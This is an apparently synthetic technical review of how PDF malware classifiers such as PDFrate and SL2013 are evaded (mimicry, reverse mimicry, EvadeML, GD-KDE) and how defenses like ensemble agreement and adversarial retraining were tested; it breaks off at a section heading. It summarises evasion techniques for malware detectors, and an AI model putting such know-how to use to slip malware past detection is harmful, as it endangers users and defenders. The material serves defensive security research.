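# Defenses against adversarial evasion of PDF malware classifiers, and how they were tested

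## How PDF malware classifiers are evaded and what a defense must show

A PDF malware classifier is a program that examines a PDF document, usually without opening it, and labels it malicious or benign. To build one, developers collect thousands of labeled files, describe each file by a list of numbers called features, and use machine learning to find the combinations of features that separate the two groups. These classifiers make very few mistakes on new files from the same collections. They do much worse against evasion attacks, in which an attacker edits a malicious file until the classifier labels it benign, while keeping the exploit working. Researchers have tried to counter these attacks by retraining the classifier on evasive files, treating disagreement within an ensemble of classifiers as a warning, and training neural networks whose label for a file provably stays the same under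 certain insertions and deletions.

The problem drew attention when PDFs were a leading carrier of malware. In *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto (2019) rank the PDF as the most dangerous infection vector from 2010 to 2014. They use "infection vector" to mean a non-executable file that exploits a flaw in the program that opens it. Malicious PDFs most often do this through JavaScript inside the document. Attackers later moved largely to Microsoft Office files, and by 2019 they were exploiting only a few of the newly disclosed flaws in Adobe Reader, though Maiorca and colleagues caution that one dangerous new flaw could change that. PDF malware remained the most studied case in evasion research, partly because the format is easy to alter.

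### The document as a tree

A PDF file has four parts. The header gives the format version, and the body holds the document's objects. A cross-reference table lists where each object sits in the file. The trailer, at the end, points to that table and identifies the root object, so a program that displays PDFs starts at the end of the file and works outward from the root. Many objects are dictionaries, which pair names with values, and a value can be a reference to another object anywhere in the file.

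*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the PDF format with a malicious file of four objects. Object 1 is the root. Its /Pages entry leads to the visible document, and its /OpenAction entry sets what happens when the file opens. In this file, /OpenAction leads to object 2, which contains a JavaScript exploit. Objects 3 and 4 describe the pages and refer to each other, because the list of pages points to each page and each page points back to the list.

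Those backward references mean that the objects form a graph with loops. A breadth-first search from the root turns the graph into a tree by keeping only the shortest route to each object. For a file of this kind the main branches look like this:

```
/Root
 ├─ /Type
 ├─ /Pages
 │    └─ /Kids
 └─ /OpenAction
      ├─ /S
      └─ /JS
           ├─ /Filter
           └─ /Length
```

A structural path is a chain of names from the root to an object, such as /Root/Pages or /Root/OpenAction/JS. The exploit and the visible pages are on separate branches, so an attacker can add hundreds of pages without changing the malicious code. Deleting /OpenAction would remove this exploit's trigger, but the exploit does not need everything on its branch. Chen and colleagues note that many PDF readers can decode the exploit without a correct /Length entry.

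### Counts and paths

Most work on defenses turns PDFs into numbers in one of two ways. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (2025) still describes PDF malware research as building mainly on PDFrate, which counts elements of the file, and Hidost, which records its structural paths.

Smutz and Stavrou (2012) introduced PDFrate in *Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features*. It describes a file by 202 features, 135 of them publicly documented. The features include the number of font objects, the number of /JavaScript markers, the number of characters in the author field, the total pixels of all images and the relative position of certain objects in the file. PDFrate runs search patterns over the raw bytes instead of parsing the document, which is fast and works on malformed files but misses anything inside compressed objects. The classifier is a random forest, an ensemble of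 1,000 decision trees that are each trained on a random part of the training data. A file's score is the share of trees that vote malicious. Smutz and Stavrou reported detection above 99% with a false positive rate (FPR), the share of benign files that a classifier calls malicious, of 0.2% or less.

Šrndić and Laskov (2013) introduced the classifier SL2013 in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*. They argued that JavaScript is too easy to hide and disguise, and that a detector does better to look at the traces it leaves in a document's structure. SL2013 therefore ignores content and records only which structural paths occur. It uses the 6,087 paths that appear in at least 1,000 files from a pool of 658,763. Each path is a binary feature, set to 1 if the file contains the path and 0 if it does not. A support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary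 between two groups of points, then labels the file as malicious or benign. The paths /Root/OpenAction/JS and /Root/Names/JavaScript point toward malware, while /Root/Metadata and /Root/Pages/Count point toward a benign file.

Hidost is the revised version of the same system. It merges paths that mean the same thing, which leaves 961 features in the version used in later retraining experiments. The name is used inconsistently in the literature. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) uses "Hidost" for the system with 6,087 paths, while Chen and colleagues use the Hidost software to extract 3,514 paths from their own training files. Both versions also need a parser to read the document's structure, which *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* describes as a weakness.

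Neither family of features directly measures whether a file is malicious. Malware authors tend to leave out metadata to keep their files small, according to Šrndić and Laskov. A classifier that treats missing metadata as a sign of malware therefore relies on a habit that malware authors can easily change. Fleury, Dubrunquez and Alouani (2021), in *PDF-Malware*, noticed that malicious files in their data usually contained little besides the payload. Adding extra objects to such files fooled a neural network in more than 98% of cases.

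However, padding affects the two kinds of features very differently. When Xu and colleagues inserted several pages from benign documents into a malicious file, its PDFrate score fell from 0.998 to 0.43, below the usual threshold of 0.5. The insertion raised the counts of pages, fonts and streams, enlarged the file, and shifted the relative positions of other objects. An attacker can keep adding pages until the page count reaches the largest integer the software can store, and the related counts rise with it.

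Structural path features record only whether a path is present. The first inserted page may add paths that the malicious file lacked, say for fonts or images, and each new path flips a feature from 0 to 1. A thousand more pages with the same internal structure flip nothing, because those features are already 1. Chen and colleagues found that insertions under /Root/Pages, however many pages they add, can flip at most 1,195 of their 3,514 features, or about a third. The 2 to the power of 1,195 possible combinations are far too many to test one by one, but the limits of the set are known. Chen and colleagues chose path features for this reason, since formally proving a claim about every possible insertion (a robustness property, in their terms) requires tight limits on how an insertion can change the input.

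### Simulated changes and working files

Real attackers edit the file itself. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, call an attack realizable when it does this and the resulting document still does its harm. Researchers can save time with a feature-space attack, which changes the document's feature values directly. This kind of attack has no actual exploit to keep working, so it usually approximates that requirement by penalizing every change or by keeping the values within a fixed distance of the originals.

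The stand-in can be wrong in both directions. An attacker can add a great deal of inert material without risking the exploit, while removing a single JavaScript tag may disable it. Some combinations of feature values correspond to no possible file, such as one more object and a smaller file size with nothing else changed. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) describe an algorithm that modified the feature values of one malicious PDF and produced a file size of minus 426,760 bytes and no JavaScript markers. The file their software could build was 26,782 bytes long and still had all three of its markers. PDFrate's features depend on one another, so each edit also changes values that the attacker meant to leave alone. Such files often came close enough to the target values to evade the classifier anyway.

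Researchers still use feature-space attacks because they take little effort to run and because nearly all mathematical methods for hardening a classifier require them. Only a test with real files can show how far hardening against simulated changes carries over to those files.

Such a test needs proof that the edited file still works, which the sandbox check is meant to provide. Xu and colleagues open each edited file in Cuckoo, which runs it in an isolated virtual machine with a vulnerable version of Acrobat Reader and logs what happens. If the file contacts the same web addresses as the original malware, they count its malicious behavior as intact. Finding the payload in the file is not enough. They also tried Wepawet, a service that looks for malicious code without confirming that a real PDF reader executes it, but it passed many variants that no longer worked.

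The check is slow and covers only malware that misbehaves in the sandbox. Of 9,688 samples whose code seemed to contain network calls, only 1,414 showed any network activity there. Results also vary between runs. When Xu and colleagues ran each of their 500 chosen files ten times, a file's most common behavior appeared in 95% of runs on average, but in only half the runs for the least stable files. The check can therefore reject an evasive file that does work, which would make a classifier look somewhat more robust than it is.

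### The attacks that serve as tests

Six attacks recur in the tests of defenses. They differ in what the attacker may change and what the attacker must know. These are separate, so an attacker who knows very little about the classifier may still have great freedom to rearrange the file.

**Mimicry** makes a malicious PDF resemble a chosen benign one. Šrndić and Laskov implemented the attack in Mimicus, the software they wrote for their study of PDFrate. It inserts text that PDFrate counts but PDF readers skip, so it can set 35 features freely and increase another 33 without changing the exploit. The attacker must know the features and have some benign files. For each malicious file, Mimicus tries imitating 30 benign files and keeps the best result.

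**GD-KDE**, short for gradient descent and kernel density estimation, comes from the same study. It follows the slope of the classifier's scoring function toward lower scores, while a second term pulls it toward regions where real benign files lie. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) traces this kind of optimization on PDFs to earlier work by Biggio and colleagues. The attacker needs the internals of a model with a smooth scoring function, so the attack can't be run directly on a random forest. Šrndić and Laskov avoided this limit by attacking a substitute model they had trained themselves. The search takes place in feature space, so the attack is realizable only if a tool such as Mimicus then turns its output into a file.

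**Reverse mimicry** instead puts a malicious payload into a benign document, so the structure stays almost entirely benign. It requires no knowledge of the classifier. Tong and colleagues ran 500 such files from earlier research through the sandbox check, and 376 showed malicious behavior.

**EvadeML**, the system of Xu and colleagues, can delete, insert or replace any object in the document tree. It generates variants of a malicious file over up to 20 generations of 48 variants each. In each generation, it discards variants that fail the sandbox check and builds the next generation from those the classifier scores as least malicious. The attacker needs a few benign documents as source material and sees the classifier's score for every submitted file, but doesn't know the model's internals and knows only roughly what kind of features it uses.

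**EvadeHC** works with less feedback, since the attacker learns only the label, malicious or benign. The attacker has a tool that alters PDFs at random and uses a hill-climbing search to move step by step toward better candidates. Dang and colleagues (2017) tested it on PDFrate and Hidost in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*.

**MalGAN** trains two neural networks together. One generates additions to a malicious file's features, and the other learns to imitate the target classifier from its decisions. The attacker must know which features the classifier uses but sees only its labels. MalGAN is strictly a feature-space attack because it doesn't build a PDF. Tong and colleagues still class it as realizable. They argue that it only adds features and that an attacker could add the corresponding objects to a real file. The second claim is more plausible for structural paths than for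 PDFrate's counts, and it remains an assumption without a sandbox check.

EvadeML can change the file more freely than the other five attacks, because those that only add material cannot remove the features that mark the file as malicious. GD-KDE requires the most knowledge of the model. A defense that stops one of these two attacks may not stop the other.

### Measures and test files

Tong and colleagues measure a defense by its evasion robustness, the percentage of malicious test files for which a given attack fails to find an evasive version. The figure applies only to the attack and budget tested. An attacker with more generations or a better search might succeed where EvadeML stopped after 20 generations. The test sets are also small. Tong and colleagues run EvadeML on 100 files, so each percentage point is one file, and small differences between classifiers mean little.

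Another measure is how much the attacker had to change. The L0 distance is the number of features that differ between the original file and its evasive version. For structural paths, it counts the paths that were added or removed. A larger L0 distance suggests that evasion has become harder, but only loosely, because inserting one elaborate page can change many features in a single step. The measure suits PDFrate's counts less well, because a page count that goes from 1 to 1,000 adds one to the distance, the same as a change from 1 to 2.

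Nearly all the files behind these numbers come from the Contagio archive, a public collection of malicious and benign PDFs that malware researchers contributed. Fleury and colleagues call it one of the most widely used datasets in the field. Smutz and Stavrou trained PDFrate on 10,000 of its documents, and Šrndić and Laskov took the 100 starting files for their attacks on PDFrate from it. Tong and colleagues trained on 10,062 Contagio files and tested on 9,735 others, while Chen and colleagues trained on 13,192 and tested on 6,146.

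This common source makes results easier to compare, but it is old. Tong and colleagues took their copy from a web page of March 2013, and the exploits in it are older. Xu and colleagues cut 10,980 malicious Contagio samples down to 500 to get files that would run reliably in the sandbox. Of these, 333 exploit flaws in Acrobat Reader catalogued in 2007, and the other 167 exploit a flaw catalogued in 2009. All 500 ran on Acrobat Reader 8.1.1 under Windows XP. Tong and colleagues used the same 500 as the pool for their EvadeML experiments. Much of the evidence on realizable attacks therefore comes from fewer than 5% of the archive's malicious files, which exploit flaws catalogued in just two different years.

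### Four questions about any reported gain

How robust a classifier appears depends heavily on which attack the testers run, as the results for PDFrate and SL2013 show. Smutz and Stavrou defended PDFrate against attackers who disguise its most informative features by adding examples of that disguise to the training data. The defense worked against that disguise, but when Šrndić and Laskov tried a different attack, detection fell below 10%. SL2013's developers simulated an attacker who adds benign features, and the number of missed files among 5,000 rose only from 28 to 30. EvadeML, which can delete and replace as well as add, then evaded the classifier on all 500 of its starting files. Tong and colleagues later found an error in how EvadeML had computed the features, but even after the correction SL2013 withstood the attack on only 16% of test files.

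The value of a test depends partly on its files. A gain on the 500 files from Contagio is evidence about old exploits that contact a network. It also matters whether the testers attacked files they had kept out of training and whether a sandbox confirmed that the evasive versions worked.

The result of an evasion test depends on what the attacker knew, but even partial knowledge can lower a classifier's scores substantially. Knowing only the features, Šrndić and Laskov lowered PDFrate's median score from almost 100% to about 33%. When they also knew the training data and the type of classifier, the score fell only a little further, to about 28%. An attacker who also knows the defense can target its weak points.

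A defense must show how much it raises the false positive rate (FPR) on benign files, because a classifier that calls every document malicious has an evasion robustness of 100% but is useless. Malicious files are rare in ordinary traffic, so even a low FPR produces many false alarms. The operational test set that Smutz and Stavrou gathered, mostly from a university network, had 99,703 benign documents and 297 malicious ones. On that set, an FPR of 0.2% means about 200 false alarms, which is fewer than the number of malicious files. An FPR of 2% would mean about 2,000, or nearly seven for every malicious file.

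## Replaying known evasive files against an ensemble that can answer "uncertain"

The easiest way to test a defense is to take files that fooled the undefended classifier and classify them again with the defense in place. Smutz and Stavrou (2016) did this in *When a Tree Falls* for PDFrate, the random forest they had introduced four years earlier. Their defense, mutual agreement analysis, leaves the forest unchanged but adds a third verdict, "uncertain", for files on which the 1,000 trees disagree too much, so that an operator can examine those files by other means.

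### Why the trees disagree

The trees differ because each is trained on a random sample of the training files, and because the training software considers only a random subset of the features each time it adds a branching point. That subset contains 42 of PDFrate's 202 features, according to an earlier technical report on the method, *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2015).

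Most trees vote the same way on a new file that resembles the training files, because they have learned from similar examples. When the file resembles none of them, each tree extrapolates from its own sample and features, and the votes split. Smutz and Stavrou expect the disagreement to grow as files lie further from the training data. To support this, they compared the first 25 trees of one forest on nine sets of evasive files. Most of those trees did better than the forest's average on some sets and worse on others, so no fixed group of trees resists evasion. The comparison shows that trees fail on different files, but it doesn't measure how far those files lie from the training data.

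Mutual agreement turns the split into a number. If v is the share of trees that vote malicious, then

A = 2 × |v − 0.5|

A is 1 when the forest is unanimous and 0 when it is evenly split. If 300 of the 1,000 trees vote malicious, v is 0.30, which is 0.20 from an even split, so A is 0.40. Canceling opposed votes gives the same answer, because the 300 malicious votes cancel 300 of the 700 benign ones and leave 400 of the 1,000 votes.

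Smutz and Stavrou require agreement of at least 0.5 in most of their tests, so this file is uncertain. A majority vote would have labeled it benign, just like a file that no tree voted malicious. At a threshold of 0.5, files with a PDFrate score of 25% or less are benign, those with 75% or more are malicious, and the rest are uncertain. Raising the threshold widens the uncertain band around 50%.

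### Mimicry files

Smutz and Stavrou used Mimicus, Šrndić and Laskov's attack software, to regenerate the 2014 attacks on PDFrate from the same data, then submitted the resulting files to the public PDFrate website. Each attack started from the same 100 Contagio files, all from PDFrate's training data. PDFrate scored all 100 at 75% or higher before the attack. The table shows the number of files in each score range afterwards.

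| Attack and attacker's knowledge | Benign (0–25%) | Uncertain (25–50%) | Uncertain (50–75%) | Malicious (75–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry: features | 2 | 70 | 26 | 2 |
| Mimicry: features, classifier type | 7 | 78 | 15 | 0 |
| Mimicry: features, training data | 10 | 64 | 26 | 0 |
| Mimicry: features, training data, classifier type | 33 | 62 | 5 | 0 |
| GD-KDE: features | 7 | 92 | 1 | 0 |
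| GD-KDE: features, training data | 4 | 95 | 0 | 1 |

An attacker with full knowledge got 95 of the 100 files below 50%, so a majority vote would pass them as benign. Letting the ensemble answer "uncertain" catches 62 of those, and 33 still pass. In the other five scenarios, a majority vote passes 72 to 99 files, while the ensemble that can answer "uncertain" passes 2 to 10.

The defense makes the attacker's knowledge more useful. In the original experiments, full knowledge lowered the median score only slightly more than knowledge of the features alone. That difference hardly matters under a majority vote, because both medians are well below 50%, but with a threshold of 25% a small shift moves many files across it. Among the mimicry attacks, the number of files that pass rises from 2 when the attacker knows only the features to 33 when the attacker has full knowledge.

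Most of the files end up in the middle because Mimicus can influence only about a third of PDFrate's features. The other features still reflect the malware, or shift in ways the attacker did not intend. Trees that rely mainly on the imitated features vote benign, while others still vote malicious. Smutz and Stavrou therefore call these attacks weak mimicry and reserve "strong" for files whose votes look like those of a real benign document.

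They also submitted the full-knowledge files to a second version of PDFrate, trained at George Mason University on more than 100,000 documents. The list of those documents is not public, so an attacker who had prepared against the Contagio version would know this classifier's features and type but not its training data. A majority vote passed 84 of the 100 files, and adding the uncertain outcome reduced this to 7. On the Contagio version, 7 files also passed when the attacker lacked the training data.

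Smutz and Stavrou then varied the agreement threshold on the University version. At 0.1, which makes only scores between 45% and 55% uncertain, 69 of the 84 files that fooled the majority vote still passed. The number fell to 31 at 0.2, 12 at 0.3 and 7 at 0.4, and stayed at 7 at the usual 0.5. Even a fairly narrow band caught most of the files because 72 of them had scores between 35% and 50%. Six files scored between 10% and 15%, and catching those required a threshold of 0.8. A band that wide also sends more benign documents to review, as Smutz and Stavrou found when they applied the method to documents from a set of 110,000 collected by a network monitor.

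### Malicious content inside benign documents

Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013), in *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*, introduced reverse mimicry to show that a detector relying on a document's structure can miss a payload hidden in a benign file. Each of their files contains a malicious executable, malicious JavaScript, or an entire malicious PDF that opens automatically with the document around it. Smutz and Stavrou drew 100 files of each kind at random and scored them with both versions of PDFrate.

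| Payload | Training set | Benign (0–25%) | Uncertain (25–50%) | Uncertain (50–75%) | Malicious (75–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executable | Contagio | 77 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| JavaScript | Contagio | 30 | 67 | 3 | 0 |
| Malicious PDF | Contagio | 93 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Executable | University | 0 | 4 | 16 | 80 |
| JavaScript | University | 0 | 22 | 55 | 23 |
| Malicious PDF | University | 81 | 19 | 0 | 0 |

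On the Contagio version, 200 of the 300 files still passed as benign, with at least three quarters of the trees voting benign on each. The attack was new to the classifier, so this result fits poorly with the idea that unfamiliar attacks make the trees disagree. The trees probably agreed on the wrong answer because a benign document with a small payload lies close to the benign training data, so they hardly needed to extrapolate.

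The University version did much better on executables and JavaScript, mostly because of its training data. A majority vote alone would have flagged 174 of those 200 files, and allowing an uncertain outcome caught the other 26.

However, Smutz and Stavrou mention in their 2015 report that they retrained the University version after Maiorca and colleagues had submitted their attack files to the website. The training set is private, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes any of those files or close relatives of them. Smutz and Stavrou also wrote in 2015 that they found the replayed files among the website's submissions with the help of server logs and antivirus labels, but in 2016 they wrote that Maiorca and colleagues had provided them. Both papers give the same file counts.

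Hiding a malicious PDF inside a benign one defeated both versions for a different reason. The inner document sits in a compressed stream, which PDFrate cannot read, so its features describe only the benign outer document. The trees correctly agree that the outer document looks benign, so analyzing their votes cannot reveal the malicious one. The University version rated 81 of the 100 files benign with high agreement, and the other 19 all scored below 50%.

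Software that unpacks the file before classifying it can solve this problem. When Smutz and Stavrou extracted the inner PDF and classified it by itself, it scored 97.6% with the Contagio version and 100% with the University version. They note that PDFrate usually runs inside a larger system that does this unpacking. All 100 files contained the same inner PDF, so the result shows only that PDFrate could recognize that one document.

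### One hundred support vector machines

A random forest varies both the training files and the features from tree to tree, so we can't tell from the PDFrate results which kind of variation matters. Smutz and Stavrou separated the two by building ensembles from support vector machines.

A single support vector machine is easy to evade with GD-KDE, the slope-following attack. The underlying method comes from *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first published in 2013. When Smutz and Stavrou reproduced the attack, a single machine gave the altered files an average malicious probability of only 8.9%. A warning band between 25% and 75% would have missed the typical file, because the attack had made the classifier confident that the file was benign.

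They then trained 100 machines, gave each one vote, and applied the same rule for uncertain outcomes. In one series of tests, they trained each machine on all the features but only a random eighth, quarter or half of the training data. The ensemble caught none of the GD-KDE files at any of these sizes. Machines that use the same features apparently place their boundaries so similarly that a file that evades one evades nearly all of them. Smutz and Stavrou had not expected this and suggest that the training set may not have been varied enough for the samples to differ.

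In the other series, each machine received all the training files but only a random share of the features (feature bagging). The table shows how many of 100 files received an acceptable verdict, which for the attacks means malicious or uncertain.

| Share of features per machine | Benign files | GD-KDE: features known | GD-KDE: features and training data known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 100 | 99 |
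| 7.5% | 41 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 93 | 99 | 92 |
| 12.5% | 94 | 5 | 1 |

Feature bagging works because each machine uses only a small part of the file. To win most of the machines' votes, an attacker must imitate benign documents across nearly all the features, not just the few that most affect a single decision boundary. Smutz and Stavrou conclude that variation in features makes disagreement among the machines a useful warning.

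The table also shows that the workable range is narrow. With 7.5% of the features per machine, the ensemble no longer recognized most benign files, and with 12.5% it missed almost every attack. Smutz and Stavrou picked 10% after seeing its results on these same attacks, and a new set of attacks might have a different best setting or none. They saw no similar need to tune random forests, though they left the question for later study.

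Even at 10%, the ensemble did not learn to recognize the attacks as malicious. Only one of the 200 GD-KDE files scored above 50%, so a majority vote would have passed the other 199. Of those, 188 scored between 25% and 50%, and 11 passed as benign. Feature bagging had moved the attack files from the benign end of the scale to the middle, where the ensemble could label them uncertain.

### The same catch with a lower threshold

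A depends only on v, the score PDFrate already reports. The evasive files the method newly catches are those scoring between 25% and 50%. An operator who kept the two ordinary verdicts and lowered the alarm threshold from 50% to 25% would catch the same files. This holds for every replay described above. The protection comes from an ensemble varied enough to give evasive files middling scores, and the agreement formula only defines that range. Smutz and Stavrou acknowledge that some operators will use the method simply to adjust the threshold.

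The uncertain outcome does change what happens to a file after it is caught, as a test in Smutz and Stavrou's 2015 report shows. They used 12,000 PDFs from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus programs. Half were malicious, which they defined as detected by at least three of those programs. Three policies can be compared using the counts for the University version of PDFrate.

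With the usual 50% threshold, PDFrate missed 215 of the 6,000 malicious files and raised 13 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 25% would reduce the misses to 95 but raise the false alarms to 165. If PDFrate can answer "uncertain," it also misses 95 malicious files, but it labels only 5 benign files malicious. Another 442 files, 282 of them malicious, are labeled uncertain and need a closer look.

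The third policy is therefore useful only if uncertain files get that closer look. Smutz and Stavrou recommend a different kind of analysis, such as running the file or having a specialist inspect it, which is practical because few files need it. Blocking every uncertain file instead has the same effect as the 25% threshold. Letting them all through causes PDFrate to miss 377 malicious files, far more than with no uncertain outcome, because the uncertain files include some that a majority vote had correctly flagged.

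An operator can also take a large number of uncertain files as a sign that a classifier is out of date, without checking the true labels. On the VirusTotal files, the University version returned "uncertain" for 3.7%, and a majority vote would have been wrong on 1.9%. For the Contagio version, trained on older and far fewer files, the figures were 18.9% and 18.1%. Smutz and Stavrou present the share of uncertain files as a way to estimate a classifier's error rate.

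The close match for the Contagio version is partly a coincidence. A majority vote would have made 2,169 errors, and only 1,318 of them were in the uncertain band. On the other 851 files, the trees strongly agreed on the wrong label, and 841 of these were malicious files labeled benign. A high uncertain rate is a good reason to suspect a classifier, but its firm verdicts can still be wrong when the rate is low.

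### Evasive files that leave the trees in agreement

*Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Perini and colleagues, 2023) later examined this weakness directly, comparing several ways to recognize evasive inputs from the behavior of the trees. One of them, called ambiguity, gives each input the suspicion score 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the ensemble's estimated probability for one of two classes. If p is the share of votes, as in PDFrate, this score equals 1 − A, so the paper's results test the same idea as mutual agreement.

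None of the eight datasets contained PDFs; they included California house prices, images of handwritten digits and web spam. The attacks changed feature values directly and did not have to produce a working file, so the numbers do not carry over to PDF malware.

The pattern is still informative because Devos and colleagues separated two kinds of attack. The first kind makes the smallest change that flips the verdict, which usually leaves the ensemble close to an even split. The second makes the ensemble as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Detection was measured by how often a method ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random normal input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For random forests, ambiguity scored 0.99 on the first kind of attack but only 0.76 on the second. For gradient-boosted trees, another common type of tree ensemble, it dropped from 0.98 to 0.63.

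Their own method records which leaf, or end point, the input reaches in each tree, and compares this combination with those of correctly classified training examples that have the same label. If even the closest example differs in many trees, the method treats the input as suspicious, whether or not the trees agree on the verdict. It scored 0.95 for random forests on the confident attacks. On PDFs, it might catch some files that get past a 25% threshold, but results on house prices and digits can't establish that. It would not help against a malicious PDF in a compressed stream, since the leaves depend on the same features that PDFrate extracts from the benign outer document.

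### Files made before the defense existed

All of the evasive PDFs in the replays came from attacks designed before mutual agreement analysis. Those attacks rarely produced files that most trees agreed were benign, unless the attacker knew everything about PDFrate or hid the payload from it. The replays cannot show what an attacker would have done knowing that mutual agreement analysis was in use.

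The Mimicus files are a somewhat better test than files that an attacker stopped improving at 49%. Šrndić and Laskov did not aim for a particular threshold, because the original description of PDFrate specified none. They used a local classifier to choose the best of each file's 30 imitations, and only afterwards counted how many scored below 50%. The search favored low scores, but it always ended after 30 attempts and did not use PDFrate's answers. A longer search could well have found more than the 33 files that passed under full knowledge.

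An attacker also doesn't need all 100 files to pass. In the full-knowledge scenario, the median score was 29% on Šrndić and Laskov's own copy of PDFrate and 28% on the real one. An attacker with that copy could predict fairly well which files would score below 25% and send only those. This is harder when the training data is secret. When Šrndić and Laskov trained their copy on substitute data, its median score was about 18% for files whose median on the real PDFrate was 37%. An attacker using it would have expected most of the files to pass, but most would have ended up in the uncertain band.

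The support vector machine results have the same limitation. The GD-KDE files were made by attacking one machine that used all the features, and were only later run against the ensemble of 100. Smutz and Stavrou argue that such an attack is infeasible against the ensemble because it has no single predictable boundary, but they did not test this by attacking the ensemble itself. Their claim is also open to doubt, because each of the 100 machines has a smooth scoring function, so their sum is smooth too. An attacker who knew the machines could try to follow the slope of that sum.

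## Retraining on real evasive files and attacking again with the same method

In real-attack retraining, developers attack their own classifier with a realizable attack, add the resulting evasive PDFs to the training data as malicious examples, retrain the classifier, and attack it again. They test the final version by running the same attack on malicious files kept out of training.

### Vaccination, a single round

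Smutz and Stavrou used a simpler form of this idea when they added disguised malware to PDFrate's training data. In some malicious training files, they replaced up to six of the most informative features with random values drawn from distributions with the same mean and standard deviation as in benign files.

Šrndić and Laskov called this "vaccination" and tested it on a random forest trained on Contagio files. They disguised ten features instead of six, varied the share of altered training files from none to all, and averaged five trials at each setting. A classifier vaccinated with random-value examples resisted the random-value attack but had no resistance to mimicry by an attacker with full knowledge. Vaccinating it with mimicry examples instead made it resist mimicry. They concluded that vaccination works against any attack the defender predicts correctly, but considered such a prediction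 unrealistic.

The random-value attack was also unrealistic because it changed feature values directly. When Šrndić and Laskov tried to build PDFs with those values, their software could set only five of the ten features, and the attack had little effect. Vaccination also stops after one round of training, so nobody attacks the vaccinated classifier to find its remaining weaknesses.

### The loop and the game behind it

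Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Conservation in Adversarial Classifier Evasion*, an early version of their study of realizable attacks, repeated the process until the attack failed. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on labeled malicious and benign files.
2. Attack this classifier, starting from each of a chosen set of malicious files (the retraining seeds).
3. Add the evasive files that pass the sandbox check to the training data, labeled malicious, and train the classifier again.
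4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack finds no evasive version of any seed, or until a set number of rounds is over.

The procedure is related to a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. The defender leads by deploying a classifier, and the attacker follows by altering files to evade it. The defender should therefore choose the classifier that does best after the attacker responds, which may differ from the one that does best on current malware.

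Let w stand for the classifier's internal settings, and let a(x, w) be the file that the attacker makes from malicious file x when facing that classifier. If the attack fails, a(x, w) is simply x. The loss L is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets further from the correct label. The defender's problem is then to

minimize over w: Σ L(w, x, benign) + Σ L(w, a(x, w), malicious)

where the first sum covers the benign training files and the second covers the malicious ones.

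Ordinary training cannot solve this directly, because the attacker's files change whenever w changes. With a realizable attack, finding a(x, w) requires running the whole attack, including the sandbox. The loop instead treats the evasive files found so far as fixed training examples. If the attack then finds nothing new, the attacker has no better response on those seeds, at least none that this attack can find. The evasive files from earlier rounds stay in the training data, so the final classifier also has to detect files made to evade earlier versions that nobody will deploy. This could make it more likely to flag benign files than the game requires.

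Some other methods assume that the attacker wants to maximize the defender's loss. In the Stackelberg game, the attacker can have a different aim, such as getting one working exploit past the classifier.

### Ten rounds with EvadeML

Earlier versions of the loop attacked every malicious training file with simulated feature changes. Tong and colleagues instead used EvadeML, which produces working PDFs, and ran it on far fewer files. They took the 500 Contagio files that Xu and colleagues had selected, used 400 for training and 100 for testing, and randomly picked 40 of the 400 as retraining seeds. Using so few saved time, and they argued it was also realistic, because much of the malware in circulation is not adapting to any particular classifier.

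Each round could add at most 40 evasive files to a training set of 5,586 malicious and 4,476 benign ones. For SL2013, the loop ended after ten rounds, when EvadeML could no longer evade it with any of the 40 seeds. Tong and colleagues extended the study to other classifiers in a 2019 USENIX Security paper. The table shows evasion robustness on the 100 test files.

| Classifier | Features | Before retraining | After retraining |
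|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 binary | 16% | 96% |
| Hidost | 961 binary | 2% | 98% |
| PDFrate | 135 real-valued | 2% | 96% |
| PDFrate, binary version | 135 binary | 100% | Not needed |

SL2013 improved gradually over the ten rounds. The median and 25th-percentile scores of the attacked test files both rose, so the typical file moved further to the malicious side of the boundary.

Retraining only slightly reduced the classifiers' performance on ordinary test files. Tong and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random benign one. For SL2013, the AUC was above 99.9% before and after retraining.

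With only 100 test files, these percentages are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 90% to 98% for a result of 96 out of 100, and about 93% to 99% for a result of 98. Even a perfect score is compatible with a true robustness of about 96%. The table therefore doesn't show that retraining worked better for Hidost than for SL2013, but the rise from 16% to 96% is far too large to be chance. The intervals also leave out some uncertainty, because EvadeML searches at random and a different 40 seeds might have produced a different classifier.

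Tong and colleagues tested the retrained classifier on new files but used the same attack, EvadeML, with the same benign PDFs as in retraining. EvadeML inserts objects from these PDFs into the files it modifies, so a classifier could do well partly by learning to recognize material from those few documents. The researchers did not test it against EvadeML with different benign PDFs.

The malicious files also resemble one another in how they can evade a classifier. In the slides *Classifiers Under Attack*, Evans (2016), one of EvadeML's developers, reported that one sequence of 85 edits evaded SL2013 on 198 of the 500 files. A classifier that learns to catch such a sequence on a few retraining seeds will probably catch it on many test files too. This helps explain how retraining with 40 seeds could prevent most of the other 100 from evading the classifier, and suggests that a more varied collection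 might need more seeds.

SL2013 starts at 16% in the table, rather than the 0% Xu and colleagues found, because Tong and colleagues fixed the bug in EvadeML's feature extraction before running their own experiments. Such a bug matters more in a retraining loop than in a single test, because it can affect the training files as well as the final measurement. The count of 198 files predates the fix and may be somewhat too high.

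### Hidost and the binary version of PDFrate

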